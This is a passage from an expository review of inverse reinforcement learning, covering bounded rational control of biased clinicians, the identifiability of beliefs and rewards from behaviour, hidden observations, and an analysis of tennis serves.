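Optimism leads to over-reaction in this example because an accurate test is good news for the clinician. The strength of the bias depends on 1/β, so small values of β have a large effect and large values are hard to tell apart. The bias disappears only as β goes to positive or negative infinity, which makes estimation awkward.

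The parameter η represents resistance to belief change. Suppose the default belief is 50% and we measure the belief cost as the divergence of the clinician's new belief from that default. A result from the better make would move her further, so its belief cost is larger, 0.193 compared with 0.020 for the worse make. With a β of 10 and an η of 100, she gives the better make a weight of only 0.30 and moves to 66% after a positive test. She is as optimistic as before, but she under-reacts because believing the test is good would require a larger change in her belief.

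In this formula, η acts only through the values. A clinician with neutral knowledge and a high η still updates correctly when a result arrives, but she avoids ordering tests because their results would disturb her beliefs. η accounts for both avoiding information and ignoring it once received, although these seem to be different problems.

The weights also depend only on the current belief and the action, so the clinician never learns from a series of conflicting results that her hospital has the worse make of test, unless the analyst includes the make in the hidden state.

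### Familiar agents as special cases

Several agents that researchers had studied separately are limits of this model:

| Setting | Resulting agent |
|---|---|
| α close to 0 | Always takes the action that it values most |
| α moderate, equal default probabilities | Softmax choice |
| α very large | Follows its default action rule |
| β close to 0 from above | Plans for the best model it considers possible |
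| β close to 0 from below | Robust planner, which prepares for the worst model |
| β very large, either sign | Bayesian planner, which keeps its neutral knowledge |
| η equal to 0 | Changes its beliefs freely |

Noisy optimality is the case in which the agent's neutral knowledge contains only the true model, its default actions are equally likely and η is zero. Because the agent has only one model to believe in, β has no effect.

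These limits include agents that nobody would call irrational. Engineers deliberately build robust planners so that a machine still performs acceptably if its model of the world is wrong. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that pessimism can steer an agent away from disasters in places it does not understand, while optimism can encourage it to explore them. A negative β may therefore reflect prudence, and whether it counts as a bias depends on what the analyst thinks the agent should do.

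### Fixed and learned parameters

Jarrett and colleagues make this judgment explicit by distinguishing normative parameters, which the analyst fixes to specify how the agent ought to decide, from descriptive parameters, which the analyst learns from behaviour. If a hospital fixes the value of diagnoses, the descriptive parameters are α, β and η. The same person can appear to have different biases if the analyst fixes something else, so a reported bias is always relative to the standard the analyst chose.

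As in inverse rational control, the records do not show what the agent believed. For each candidate set of parameters, the computer:

1. solves the equations above to obtain the decision and recognition policies;
2. works out which beliefs the agent could have reached after each recorded result, and how probable each one is;
3. averages the probability of the recorded action over those beliefs;
4. multiplies these probabilities over the whole record, allowing for what each action reveals about the agent's belief.

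A sampling procedure then draws possible parameter values, picking those that explain the records well more often. This gives a spread of plausible values, so an analyst can see when the data leave a parameter uncertain.

Each parameter affects the clinician's decisions differently. If α is high, two patients with identical test results may receive different treatment. A low positive β makes the clinician act too soon on average, and a high η makes her order fewer tests or respond less to them. These effects overlap, however. In the one-test example, the effects of a β of 10 and an η of about 51 cancel, so the clinician again gives both makes equal weight. Estimating the two parameters separately requires records of other situations in which their effects differ.

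### Two agents that look alike

Jarrett and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated trajectories of a diagnosis task, the source of the clinic example. To see what happens when an analyst mistakes biases for preferences, they simulated two agents with the same reward but different biases. The reward was −36 for a wrong diagnosis and 10 for a correct one, a ratio of −3.60.

Jarrett and colleagues first applied ordinary reward inference, which assumes unbiased agents, and got a ratio of −2.70 for one agent and −2.60 for the other. These figures would suggest that both agents care roughly a quarter less about errors than they really do, and that the two hardly differ. When the researchers instead fixed the reward at its true value and estimated the biases, they could tell the agents apart.

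A hospital that trusted the first analysis might lecture both clinicians on how serious a wrong diagnosis is, which they already know. With the second analysis, it would see that the two clinicians need different kinds of help.

But the comparison favoured bounded rational control, which started with the exact reward, while ordinary inference falsely assumed that the agents had no biases. Bounded rational control also had the right family of biases, because the simulated agents came from the model itself. If an analyst fixed the wrong reward, the method would presumably infer a false bias from the difference in preferences, just as ordinary inference inferred false preferences from the biases. The test supports modelling biases when the reward is known, but it doesn't show how often an analyst of real clinicians knows the reward.

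Hüyük has published the code for these experiments, with scripts for the simulated diagnoses, the ratios and the medical study described next. Anyone can repeat the simulations, but they need separate permission to use the patient data.

### Clinicians and Alzheimer's patients

The real data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of older people, some of whom have or develop dementia. Jarrett and colleagues started with 1,737 patients and kept 1,626, with a median of three visits each. A patient's hidden state was normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. At each visit, the clinician chose whether to order a brain scan, and a cognitive test gave further evidence. The researchers fixed the reward and used the clinicians' choices to estimate β.

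| Patients | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Overall | 3.86 |
| Carriers of ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease | 601.74 |
| Women | 920.70 |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 |

On their reading, clinicians were much less optimistic when assessing patients in the last three groups, all of which have a higher risk of the disease. A hospital might want to discover a pattern like this, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

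The size of the tilt depends on 1/β, which is 0.26 for the overall figure and between 0.0004 and 0.0017 for the three groups. In the one-test clinic, the three group values would lead to beliefs of 70.07%, 70.05% and 70.02% after a positive test. Rewards in the Alzheimer's model may have a different scale, but unless they are in the hundreds, all three groups are effectively neutral and their ranking means little. When the data can barely distinguish such values, the estimates may reflect the prior or chance more than the clinicians.

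The overall value of 3.86 is also puzzling. In a study of older people, most patients probably belong to at least one of the three groups. If clinicians were neutral about all three groups, they would have to be extremely optimistic about the remaining patients, younger men without the gene variant, to bring the overall value down that far. Such a gap is possible, but an unstable estimate seems at least as likely an explanation.

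The sampling procedure also worked with the logarithms of the parameters, which restricted β to positive values, so it could find optimism or neutrality but never pessimism. If clinicians were pessimistic about patients over 75, the closest available fit would be a very large positive β, which is what the researchers found. Estimating 1/β instead would avoid this problem, because 1/β passes smoothly through zero from optimism to pessimism.

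Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, since nobody recorded what the clinicians believed. Carriers of ApoE4 and people over 75 are more likely to develop dementia, so if the fixed dynamics described an average patient, a clinician who correctly allowed for the extra risk would appear less optimistic than one who ignored it. Many of the scans may not reflect clinical judgment, because the study's research protocol schedules them in advance. Jarrett and colleagues offer the analysis as an illustration of how an auditor might use the method, and it is more convincing as an illustration than as a finding about doctors.

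### Wishful thinking and plain mistakes

Bounded rational control is meant to cover imperfect knowledge of the environment as well as biased beliefs, but β allows for only one kind of false belief. The agent's beliefs can differ from its neutral knowledge only by shifting toward higher value, or toward lower value if β is negative. Many mistakes don't consistently favor either. For example, the simulated user of Reddy and colleagues thought that the left button moved her down. Optimism could explain this when her target is below her. When the target is above her, an optimist would expect the same button to move her up, but a confused user would still expect it to move her down.

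The Lunar Lander players' behavior is harder to explain. They acted as if the game were slower than it was, and a slower game is presumably easier, so either optimism or a mistake about the physics could be responsible. Changing the rewards would help distinguish the two, because only optimism should vary with them. In the one-test clinic, for example, a clinician with a β of 10 acts as if the test were 72.6% accurate when a wrong diagnosis subtracts 18, 74.1% when it subtracts 36, and 76.5% when it subtracts 72. A clinician who had misread the manufacturer's leaflet would act on the same figure each time.

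The optimist's opinion of the test also depends on whether she needs it. If she is already 99% sure that the patient is ill, no single result will change her diagnosis, so both makes are worth the same to her and she considers the test 70% accurate, as a neutral clinician would. This may describe someone who talks herself into relying on a tool because she has no alternative, but it is a poor description of someone with a stable false belief.

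The model can represent plain mistakes through the neutral knowledge, σ0. Jarrett and colleagues allow σ0 to be any prior, so an analyst can put the false belief there and let β describe any optimism on top of it. This answers the objection in principle, but the analyst then has to know the false belief or estimate it. Estimating it raises the same problem Reddy and colleagues faced, because many subjective dynamics may fit the same actions. The analyst would also have to work out from a clinician's behaviour how much of her trust in her tests comes from bad information and how much from optimism.

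### "As-if" parameters

Jarrett and colleagues claim only that people behave as if they had these parameters. They accept that no clinician calculates her divergence from a default belief and multiplies it by η. Economists and computer scientists make the same kind of claim when they attribute a reward function to someone. Jarrett and colleagues respond to doubts about a particular description by checking how well the fitted model reproduces the behaviour.

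An as-if description is enough for some purposes. If the model predicts which patients will get a scan, a hospital can use it to plan capacity and to compare two departments in the same terms, even if it does not describe how their clinicians actually think. The model is less useful for choosing a remedy, because a misinformed clinician and a wishful one need different help, and β distinguishes between them only if σ0 is correct.

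A good fit does not solve the problem either, because different combinations of parameters can fit equally well. Jarrett and colleagues leave open when behaviour is enough to determine the parameters. Fixing the reward removes the most obvious source of ambiguity. The spread of sampled values shows some of the remaining ambiguity, but only within the assumptions the analyst has already made.

### Related and later models

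Other researchers have tried to estimate the reward and the agent's limitations together, so that the analyst does not have to assume either in advance. Rawat and Rust describe work on rational inattention that recovers an agent's reward and its cost of acquiring information from the same choices. They also discuss Bayesian theory of mind, a tradition in cognitive science that treats people as planners who act on possibly false beliefs. Its researchers mainly study how an observer infers someone's beliefs and desires by asking what would make that person's actions sensible.

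*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2024) criticizes standard models for adding noise to optimal decisions instead of simulating the limits that cause errors. It represents an agent as an algorithm that improves its answer step by step and may have to stop early. The analyst infers the number of steps, called the inference budget, together with the agent's goals. A clinician with a small inference budget might consider the next test but not the one after it. Her errors would concentrate in problems that require looking far ahead, whereas α in bounded rational control depends only on how much value is at stake.

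The closest successor deals with misperceived dynamics. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the 2021 model among studies of human bias in simple, highly constrained settings, and set out to estimate rewards and subjective dynamics in larger ones. They choose both to maximise the average over the recorded steps of

log π(a | s) + λ log T̃(s′ | s, a)

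The first term favors explanations that make the expert's actions likely. The second favors subjective dynamics that match what happened. The weight λ represents how strongly the analyst believes the expert understands the environment.

The second term is needed because an action can look attractive either because it leads to a large reward or because the agent wrongly thinks it leads somewhere good. Wei and colleagues show that without this term, the fitting procedure raises the reward and also shifts the dynamics so that the expert's actions seem to lead to better states. They demonstrate this with a simulated expert that crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one. With a λ of 0.001, the estimated dynamics included diagonal moves, which the real grid did not allow, and these tended to point towards the goal. The estimated reward was also too spread out. Raising λ to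 0.5 or 10 made the illegal moves rarer and concentrated the reward nearer the goal.

The estimation procedure produced the optimistic dynamics in the grid example, even though the expert was not engaging in wishful thinking, so any estimate of optimism could have the same problem. Bounded rational control is less exposed to it when the analyst fixes the reward correctly, but if the reward is slightly wrong, the estimate of β could absorb the error.

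As a useful side effect, a high λ keeps the estimated dynamics accurate where there are data and makes them as unfavourable as possible elsewhere, so an agent trained on them avoids unfamiliar situations. In tests on simulated robots, at least one version of the method beat the existing alternatives in six of nine settings. The experts in these tests were competent, however, and the aim was to reproduce their performance. Wei and colleagues leave to future work the question of which priors would allow reliable inferences about biased people's rewards and beliefs.

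## What behaviour alone cannot tell apart

A quantity in a model is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. For example, the clinician's loss from a wrong diagnosis is identifiable from her decisions if no two values of the loss would produce the same decisions. If two values would, records of more patients would show more precisely how she decides, but not which value is correct.

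Behavioural data often rule out some possibilities and leave others open. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe the remaining ambiguity using a behavioural model, a function f that maps a reward to the policy of an agent with that reward. The function includes the dynamics of the environment. If f(R1) = f(R2), no data on the agent's policy can distinguish R1 from R2. The ambiguity therefore consists of all the changes to a reward that leave the policy the same, and its extent depends on f.

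The ambiguity is larger when the agent's beliefs are also unknown, as Rawat and Rust show by counting unknowns. In a problem with ten states and three actions, a policy consists of 20 free probabilities, two for each state. The unknowns are 30 numbers for the reward, 270 for the believed dynamics, and one for the discount factor. Even if we know the policy exactly, we cannot determine these 301 numbers from it.

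### Rewards that fit a perfect agent

Even if the analyst knows that the clinician is ideal, with correct beliefs and no errors, some ambiguity remains about her rewards. Her rule is to declare a diagnosis once one kind of result leads by three. If we double all of her rewards, so that a test subtracts 2, a correct diagnosis adds 20 and a wrong one subtracts 72, every value doubles and the rule stays the same. If we change only the loss from a wrong diagnosis and keep the other two rewards at their original values, the same rule is best for any loss between about 32 and 74.

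Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour if the decisions never end, because every policy collects the same extra amount. In the clinic, however, a declaration closes the case. If each action brought an extra 2, a test would add 1 to the clinician's reward, and she would do best to test forever. To keep her behaviour the same, the reward for closing a case must also make up for the extra rewards she gives up by closing it. At a discount factor of 0.95, 2 per step forever is worth 40. The new rewards are +1 for a test, +50 for a correct diagnosis and +4 for a wrong one. All her values rise by 40, and she still waits for a lead of three. But an analyst who inferred these rewards might think that she enjoys testing and benefits from misdiagnosing people.

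This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Choose any function h that gives a number to each state, and let

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The agent gains h(s′) on entering a state and loses it on leaving. The discount factor in front of the sum makes the gain and loss cancel exactly, so over a whole path only −h for the starting state remains. This shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. If the problem ends, h must be zero at the end. The rewards of +1, +50 and +4 come from setting h to −40 for an open case and 0 for a closed one.

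Shaping also leaves softmax choice unchanged. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. At a lead of 2, a softmax clinician who plans with soft values at a temperature of 1 declares about 30% of the time, so the reward there is −1.20 for declaring and −0.36 for testing. Rewards set this way at every lead fit her behaviour perfectly, but they make planning pointless because every state has a soft value of zero.

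Equivalent rewards stop being equivalent when the dynamics change. If the hospital buys better tests, the clinician has a reason to revise her rule under her true reward. Under the log-probability reward, every state is still worth zero whatever the tests, so the analyst would predict that she will choose exactly as before at each belief. A reward that fits past behaviour perfectly may therefore fail to predict behaviour in other conditions.

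All of this assumes exponential discounting, with weights of γ^t. Skalse and Abate also study agents that discount in other ways, such as hyperbolically, where a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). In their example, k is 1, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 one step later, and the benefits give 30 one step after that. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to staying away. After the agent buys the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home. An analyst who sees this behaviour and assumes exponential discounting has to suppose that the agent values the membership itself.

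Shaped rewards agree on the best policy as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity is more serious for agents that do not discount exponentially, because their behaviour may not contain enough information to work out the best policy even in an unchanged environment.

### Careless or indifferent

The softmax formula uses values only after dividing them by the temperature. A clinician with the original rewards and a temperature of 1 therefore makes each choice with the same probability as one with doubled rewards and a temperature of 2. The data can determine the ratio of reward to temperature, but not either one separately.

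This does no harm if the analyst only wants to know how one person weighs one thing against another. For both clinicians, a wrong diagnosis matters 3.6 times as much as a correct one. But suppose a hospital wants to know why one clinician is more erratic than the other. She may differ only in being less careful, or only in being less concerned about her patients. An analyst who sets everybody's temperature to 1, as many do, will always conclude that she is less concerned.

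### Probability times utility

Behaviour is also a poor guide to whether someone thinks an outcome unlikely or simply does not mind it. Suppose that a clinician considers illness 80% likely and has to choose a treatment at once. The expected value of each treatment is

0.8 × (its value if the patient is ill) + 0.2 × (its value if the patient is healthy)

A colleague gives illness half as much weight as the clinician does, 0.4 instead of 0.8, and leaves the weight on health at 0.2. Rescaled to add up to 1, his weights become probabilities of 67% and 33%. He also cares twice as much about what happens to ill patients. The halving and doubling cancel, and the rescaling multiplies all of his expected values by 5/3, so he and the clinician will agree on every choice between treatments even though they disagree about how likely the patient is to be ill.

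The same problem affects the theory from which economists derive subjective probability. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to infer both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her choices between acts. An act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, as a bet or an insurance contract does. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, writes the expected utility of an act f as

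Σ μ(s) u_s(f(s)), where the sum is over all states s

Here μ(s) is the person's probability for state s, and u_s is her utility for consequences in that state. If we replace μ with any other probabilities μ̃ that rule out no state, and each u_s with u_s × μ(s) / μ̃(s), the new probability cancels and each act's sum is unchanged. Savage reached a single set of probabilities only by assuming state-independent utility, meaning that a consequence is worth the same to the person whatever the state.

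Tsakas illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome and may or may not recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance contract that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the contract, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he does not. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think recovery is nine times as likely as paralysis, a probability of 90%. But she may value money more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. If it is worth twice as much to her then, the same indifference implies a probability of 82%. If it is worth nine times as much, the probability is 50%.

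Her other choices between such contracts would not settle the matter. They could show that she prefers more money to less in both states and has the same attitude to risk in both. A state-independent utility would then fit her choices, but it might not be her true utility. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, recounts that Savage admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but was willing to live with it "until something better comes along".

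Some theorists reply that the problem is harmless, since every version of a person's probabilities and utilities predicts the same choices. Tsakas accepts this for predictions about the same kind of choice but points out that people want to know beliefs for other reasons. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to use the answer, and does not care whether the expert will buy a house. The problem also affects economists who test whether wishes distort beliefs. If supporters of a party bet heavily on its victory, they may be overconfident, or money may be worth more to them if their side wins.

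### Believing it works or liking to do it

In decisions that unfold over time, beliefs about the dynamics take the place of beliefs about the state. Suppose we replace the agent's subjective dynamics, T̃, with any others, T̂. We can make up for the difference by changing the reward to

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ [ T̃(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a) ] V(s′)

Here V gives the values the agent expects under its original beliefs. These values also solve the new Bellman equation, so the action values and choices stay the same. If the analyst places no restrictions on the reward, any subjective dynamics can explain any behaviour.

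For example, suppose that a clinician values a cured patient at 10 and a failure at 0, and that prescribing a drug subtracts 1. If she thinks the drug has a 60% chance of working by the next step, prescribing is worth −1 + 0.95 × 0.6 × 10, or 4.7, to her. A colleague thinks the drug has only a 40% chance of working but gets 1.9 from prescribing it, perhaps because patients are grateful. Prescribing is worth 4.7 to him as well. An observer who saw only their prescriptions could not tell whether either clinician was more confident in the drug or wanted to please patients.

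Economists usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's subjective dynamics match the true ones. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Even under this assumption, the reward remains ambiguous, and economists often remove that ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. If the discount factor and temperature are also known, there are then as many unknown rewards as free choice probabilities, and the data determine all the unknown rewards. But if the analyst fixes the wrong values, the model still fits perfectly and the estimates of the other rewards are wrong.

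### A planner and a reward

So far the analyst has known how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. Their argument starts from three premises:

- A person consists of a reward, R, and a planner, p, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy. All of the person's biases and limitations belong to the planner.
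- The analyst knows the environment and the person's entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise.
- The analyst assumes nothing about which planners people have.

A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward explains the person if p(R) is her policy. Every reward belongs to some pair that explains her, because one planner ignores the reward and always returns the policy she follows. More observation cannot help, since the analyst already knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows solely from what is.

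A helper trying to act on the person's behalf could serve them badly. A policy's regret is the gap between what it achieves and the best that any policy could achieve. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy the helper adopts, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

Results like this rarely trouble scientists, who prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. The more surprising part of the paper is an argument that simplicity does not help here. It uses three degenerate pairs, each of which fits any policy. Applied to the clinician who declares at a lead of two, they look like this:

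| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows her actual policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything else and always fails |

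Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given any pair of planner and reward that explains the clinician, one short instruction to run the planner on the reward produces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

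Simplicity also can't reliably tell a reward from its opposite. Suppose we take the planner and reward that correctly describe the clinician, reverse the sign of the reward, and have a new planner reverse it again before planning. The new pair describes a clinician who wants to misdiagnose people but plans as if she wanted to diagnose them correctly. It predicts exactly the same behaviour as the correct description and is hardly any longer.

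Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture the remaining step, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible pair must specify the exact strength of every bias. In a well-known experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, between people and within one person over time, so a particular judgment adds information that the policy does not contain.

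### How far the result reaches

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and everything else is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which reversing a sign or picking the largest number in a list takes little code. Ordinary languages are reasonable in this sense, so the objection has little force.

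However, small differences in length may matter more than their argument suggests. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves the probability of an explanation, so ten make it about a thousand times less likely. If reversing the clinician's reward and planner takes ten bits, this prior would strongly favour the normal clinician over the backward one. The proof shows only that the two descriptions have similar lengths, not which is shorter.

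The conjecture is also open to doubt, because the shortest way to describe everything a person would do may be to state what she wants and how she plans. In that case, the shortest program for the pair with no reward would still contain her real reward, inside the part that calculates her policy, and the sensible pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones. An analyst still could not use simplicity to choose between them, but might find her preferences by looking inside the program. Recognising them would require an assumption about what preferences look like.

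The most important reply concerns the third premise. Nobody who studies real people considers every planner equally plausible, and a planner that ignores its reward is not a credible model of a doctor. Jarrett and colleagues accept that an analyst must assume something to learn anything, but say that the assumptions can be much weaker than perfect rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann do not dispute this. They call these normative assumptions, and point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often reach the same judgements. If the theorem is right, people can do this only because they share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

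The theorem therefore shows that we need some knowledge from outside the behaviour to infer preferences, not that preferences are unknowable. Asking people what they want does not remove this need, because answers are also behaviour, and to interpret them we have to assume that people usually try to answer truthfully.

### Three clinicians with one rule

Restricting the planner gets rid of the clinician who wants nothing and the one who gets everything backwards. It may still leave several explanations that are entirely believable. Consider three clinicians who all plan well by their own lights and never choose at random:

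- The misinformed clinician thinks that the tests are right 80% of the time.
- The over-reacting clinician knows that the figure is 70%, but updates with a b of about 1.64 and does not realise it.
- The tolerant clinician has correct beliefs and updates correctly, but assigns a loss of 27 instead of 36 to a wrong diagnosis.

Solving each clinician's problem gives the following values, as she would estimate them herself:

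| Clinician | Lead of 1: declare | Lead of 1: test on | Lead of 2: declare | Lead of 2: test on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 0.80 | 4.79 | 7.29 | 6.82 |
| Over-reacting | 0.80 | 2.32 | 7.29 | 5.93 |
| Tolerant | −1.10 | 1.53 | 4.26 | 3.95 |

All three test at a lead of 0 or 1 and declare at a lead of 2. Because the problem is symmetric between illness and health, they act the same way after every possible sequence of results, so even a million patient records would not distinguish them. The two simulated agents of Jarrett and colleagues posed the same difficulty for ordinary reward inference.

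The distinction matters when someone tries to improve the clinicians' decisions. Suppose the hospital requires everyone to wait for a lead of three. The misinformed and over-reacting clinicians each gain 0.32 per patient, because the rule corrects a mistake. The tolerant clinician was not making a mistake, and by her own values the rule makes her worse off by 0.38 per patient. Behaviour also cannot show whether the hospital should respect those values.

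Nor is 27 a special number. The following table shows which losses make a lead of two the best place to stop, depending on how accurate the clinician thinks the tests are:

| Believed accuracy | Losses that fit her behaviour |
|---|---|
| 60% | 19 to 34 |
| 70% | 11 to 32 |
| 80% | 9 to 49 |
| 90% | 14 to 164 |

If we assume that she knows the true accuracy, we can at least conclude that her loss is below about 32. Without that assumption, she might mind a wrong diagnosis more than four times as much as the hospital does and still stop at two.

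Occasional errors do not reliably distinguish the clinicians. Softmax choice depends on the size of the gaps between values as well as on which action is best, so clinicians with the same best actions can err at different rates. At a temperature of 1, the over-reacting clinician would declare at a lead of 1 in 18% of cases and at a lead of 2 in 80%, while the misinformed clinician would do so in 1.8% and 62%. But the tolerant clinician would match both of the misinformed clinician's figures if her temperature were 0.66. These two would differ noticeably only at a lead of 3, where the misinformed clinician would order a needless test 19% of the time and the tolerant one 11%. An analyst could use this difference only if the clinicians' errors followed the softmax formula closely, and there is little reason to trust the formula in that much detail.

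### What the clinician saw

Another explanation is that the clinician knew something the analyst does not. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe one treatment to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else. If nobody records blood pressure, an analyst may conclude that the second treatment is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. The data are equally consistent with every decision being right. Which conclusion is more plausible depends on whether one has more confidence in the completeness of the records or in the doctors' judgement.

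The same can happen in the clinic. Suppose an ideal clinician notices a symptom that is as informative as one test but does not record it. She declares a diagnosis when the tests and the symptom together favour it by three. The recorded lead is then two if the symptom agrees with the tests and four if it does not. When the recorded lead first reaches two, the symptom agrees 64% of the time, so she usually declares at that point. An analyst who knows her reward but not the symptom would think that she makes the wrong choice in most of these cases, and no temperature can explain choosing wrongly most of the time. The analyst would probably infer that she does not much mind a wrong diagnosis, when she is actually choosing ideally with information the analyst lacks.

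Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing from the records if the decision-makers were close to optimal. They do not try to recover that information. Their method first fits one reward to all the records, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It then freezes that reward and fits an adjustment to it for each patient, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments as small as possible. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information the records may lack. The penalty applies once per patient, not once per decision, so a hidden fact that affects several decisions counts only once.

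In simulations with known gaps, the measure gave the expected results. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined whether a simulated traveller went left or right, 1.1 when the same fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when each turn depended on its own hidden fact. Adjustments also grew in a simulation of cancer treatment as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

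They then studied real records of patients with low blood pressure in intensive care. Using all the information, the ordinary method matched 63% of the clinicians' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. The average adjustment was 5.63. When the researchers hid everything except the time, it rose to 13.66. Restoring the measurements with little relevance to treatment reduced it only to 13.56, so the size of the adjustment depends on the relevance of the missing data rather than the amount.

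These sizes depend on the assumption that the clinicians are experts and on the temperature, which Benac and colleagues fix at 0.3 to make their results comparable. Since the method represents a missing fact as a change in the reward for one patient, a doctor with different priorities or a habit of her own could produce the same effect. The 5.63 could reflect bedside observations, disagreements between doctors or ordinary mistakes.

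## What separates beliefs from preferences

An analyst who cannot tell beliefs from preferences needs information beyond the recorded choices. Some analysts assume it, for example by treating the reward as known. Others collect it by changing the conditions or asking people what they expect. These methods identify different things, and most can fail without worsening the model's fit.

### Assuming the reward

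If an analyst knows what a person wants, any gap between that person's behaviour and ideal behaviour must come from the person's beliefs or from errors in choice. Reddy and colleagues relied on this when they gave people training tasks with known goals. Professional sport offers similarly clear goals outside the laboratory. Rawat and Rust cite a study of tennis serves where the reward can reasonably be treated as known, with a value of 1 if the server wins the service game and 0 otherwise.

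*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on ten pairings of elite players on hard courts. A server aims to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The server's chance of winning the point depends on how likely a serve in that direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does. The researchers estimated these probabilities in two ways. First, they used only what happened on court, so this estimate describes the real dynamics. Second, they assumed that the server was maximising some objective and looked for the probabilities that best explained both the choices and the outcomes. They interpret this second set as the server's beliefs.

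The players' serves were far from ideal. Nadal won 71% of his service games against Djokovic. The researchers calculate that he would have won about 92% with the best choice of directions, if Djokovic had not adapted. (Small gains add up in tennis: a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of games.)

The beliefs an analyst infers for the players depend on the aim the analyst assumes they have. Anderson and colleagues tried three aims: winning the game, winning the current point, and winning on the current serve without considering a second serve. The table compares the actual results with those a server would expect under the beliefs inferred for two of these aims.

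| Server and receiver | Games won | Expected, if the aim is the point | Expected, if the aim is the game | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% | 87% |
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% | 88% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 80% | 94% |

If servers aim to win the game, most of them must badly underrate their chances. If they only aim to win the point, their overall expectations are about right, though they still misjudge which serve directions work best. A server with correct beliefs would win almost as many games by playing for each point as by playing for the whole game. The choice between these aims therefore hardly affects what good play looks like, even though it greatly changes the beliefs the analyst infers.

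Even in a sport with explicit rules, the players' reward was less certain than it seemed. Rawat and Rust call winning the game a reasonable reward, but a model based on it did best for only one of the ten pairings. Models based on winning the point did best for four, and those based on winning on the current serve did best for three. For the other two, a purely descriptive model with no aim did best.

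Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players optimise well but have false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths. However, servers also vary their direction to stay unpredictable, which could also explain the result. The estimated temperatures were close to zero, so random error can account for little of this variation in the model, and the model fits only if servers consider the directions almost equally good. A player who varies direction to stay unpredictable would therefore look to the analyst like one who cannot tell a good direction from a bad one. Still, the researchers found mixed strategies that are harder to detect and would have beaten the real ones, so the players were probably making some kind of mistake.

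A hospital could make the reward known by giving its clinicians simulated patients and paying them by a stated score. The tolerant clinician, who normally assigns a loss of 27 to a wrong diagnosis, would wait for a lead of three if she adopted the stated loss of 36. The misinformed and over-reacting clinicians would still stop at two. The exercise would show whether a clinician stopped at two because of a preference or a mistake, but it would not show which mistake she was making.

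### Assuming correct beliefs

Economists more often fix the beliefs by assuming rational expectations. They can then estimate the dynamics from what happened and the reward from people's choices. Rawat and Rust report that, with some restrictions on rewards, rational expectations can also make the discount factor identifiable. On Anderson and colleagues' interpretation, however, some of the best tennis players in the world do not have rational expectations, despite years of practice and large prizes.

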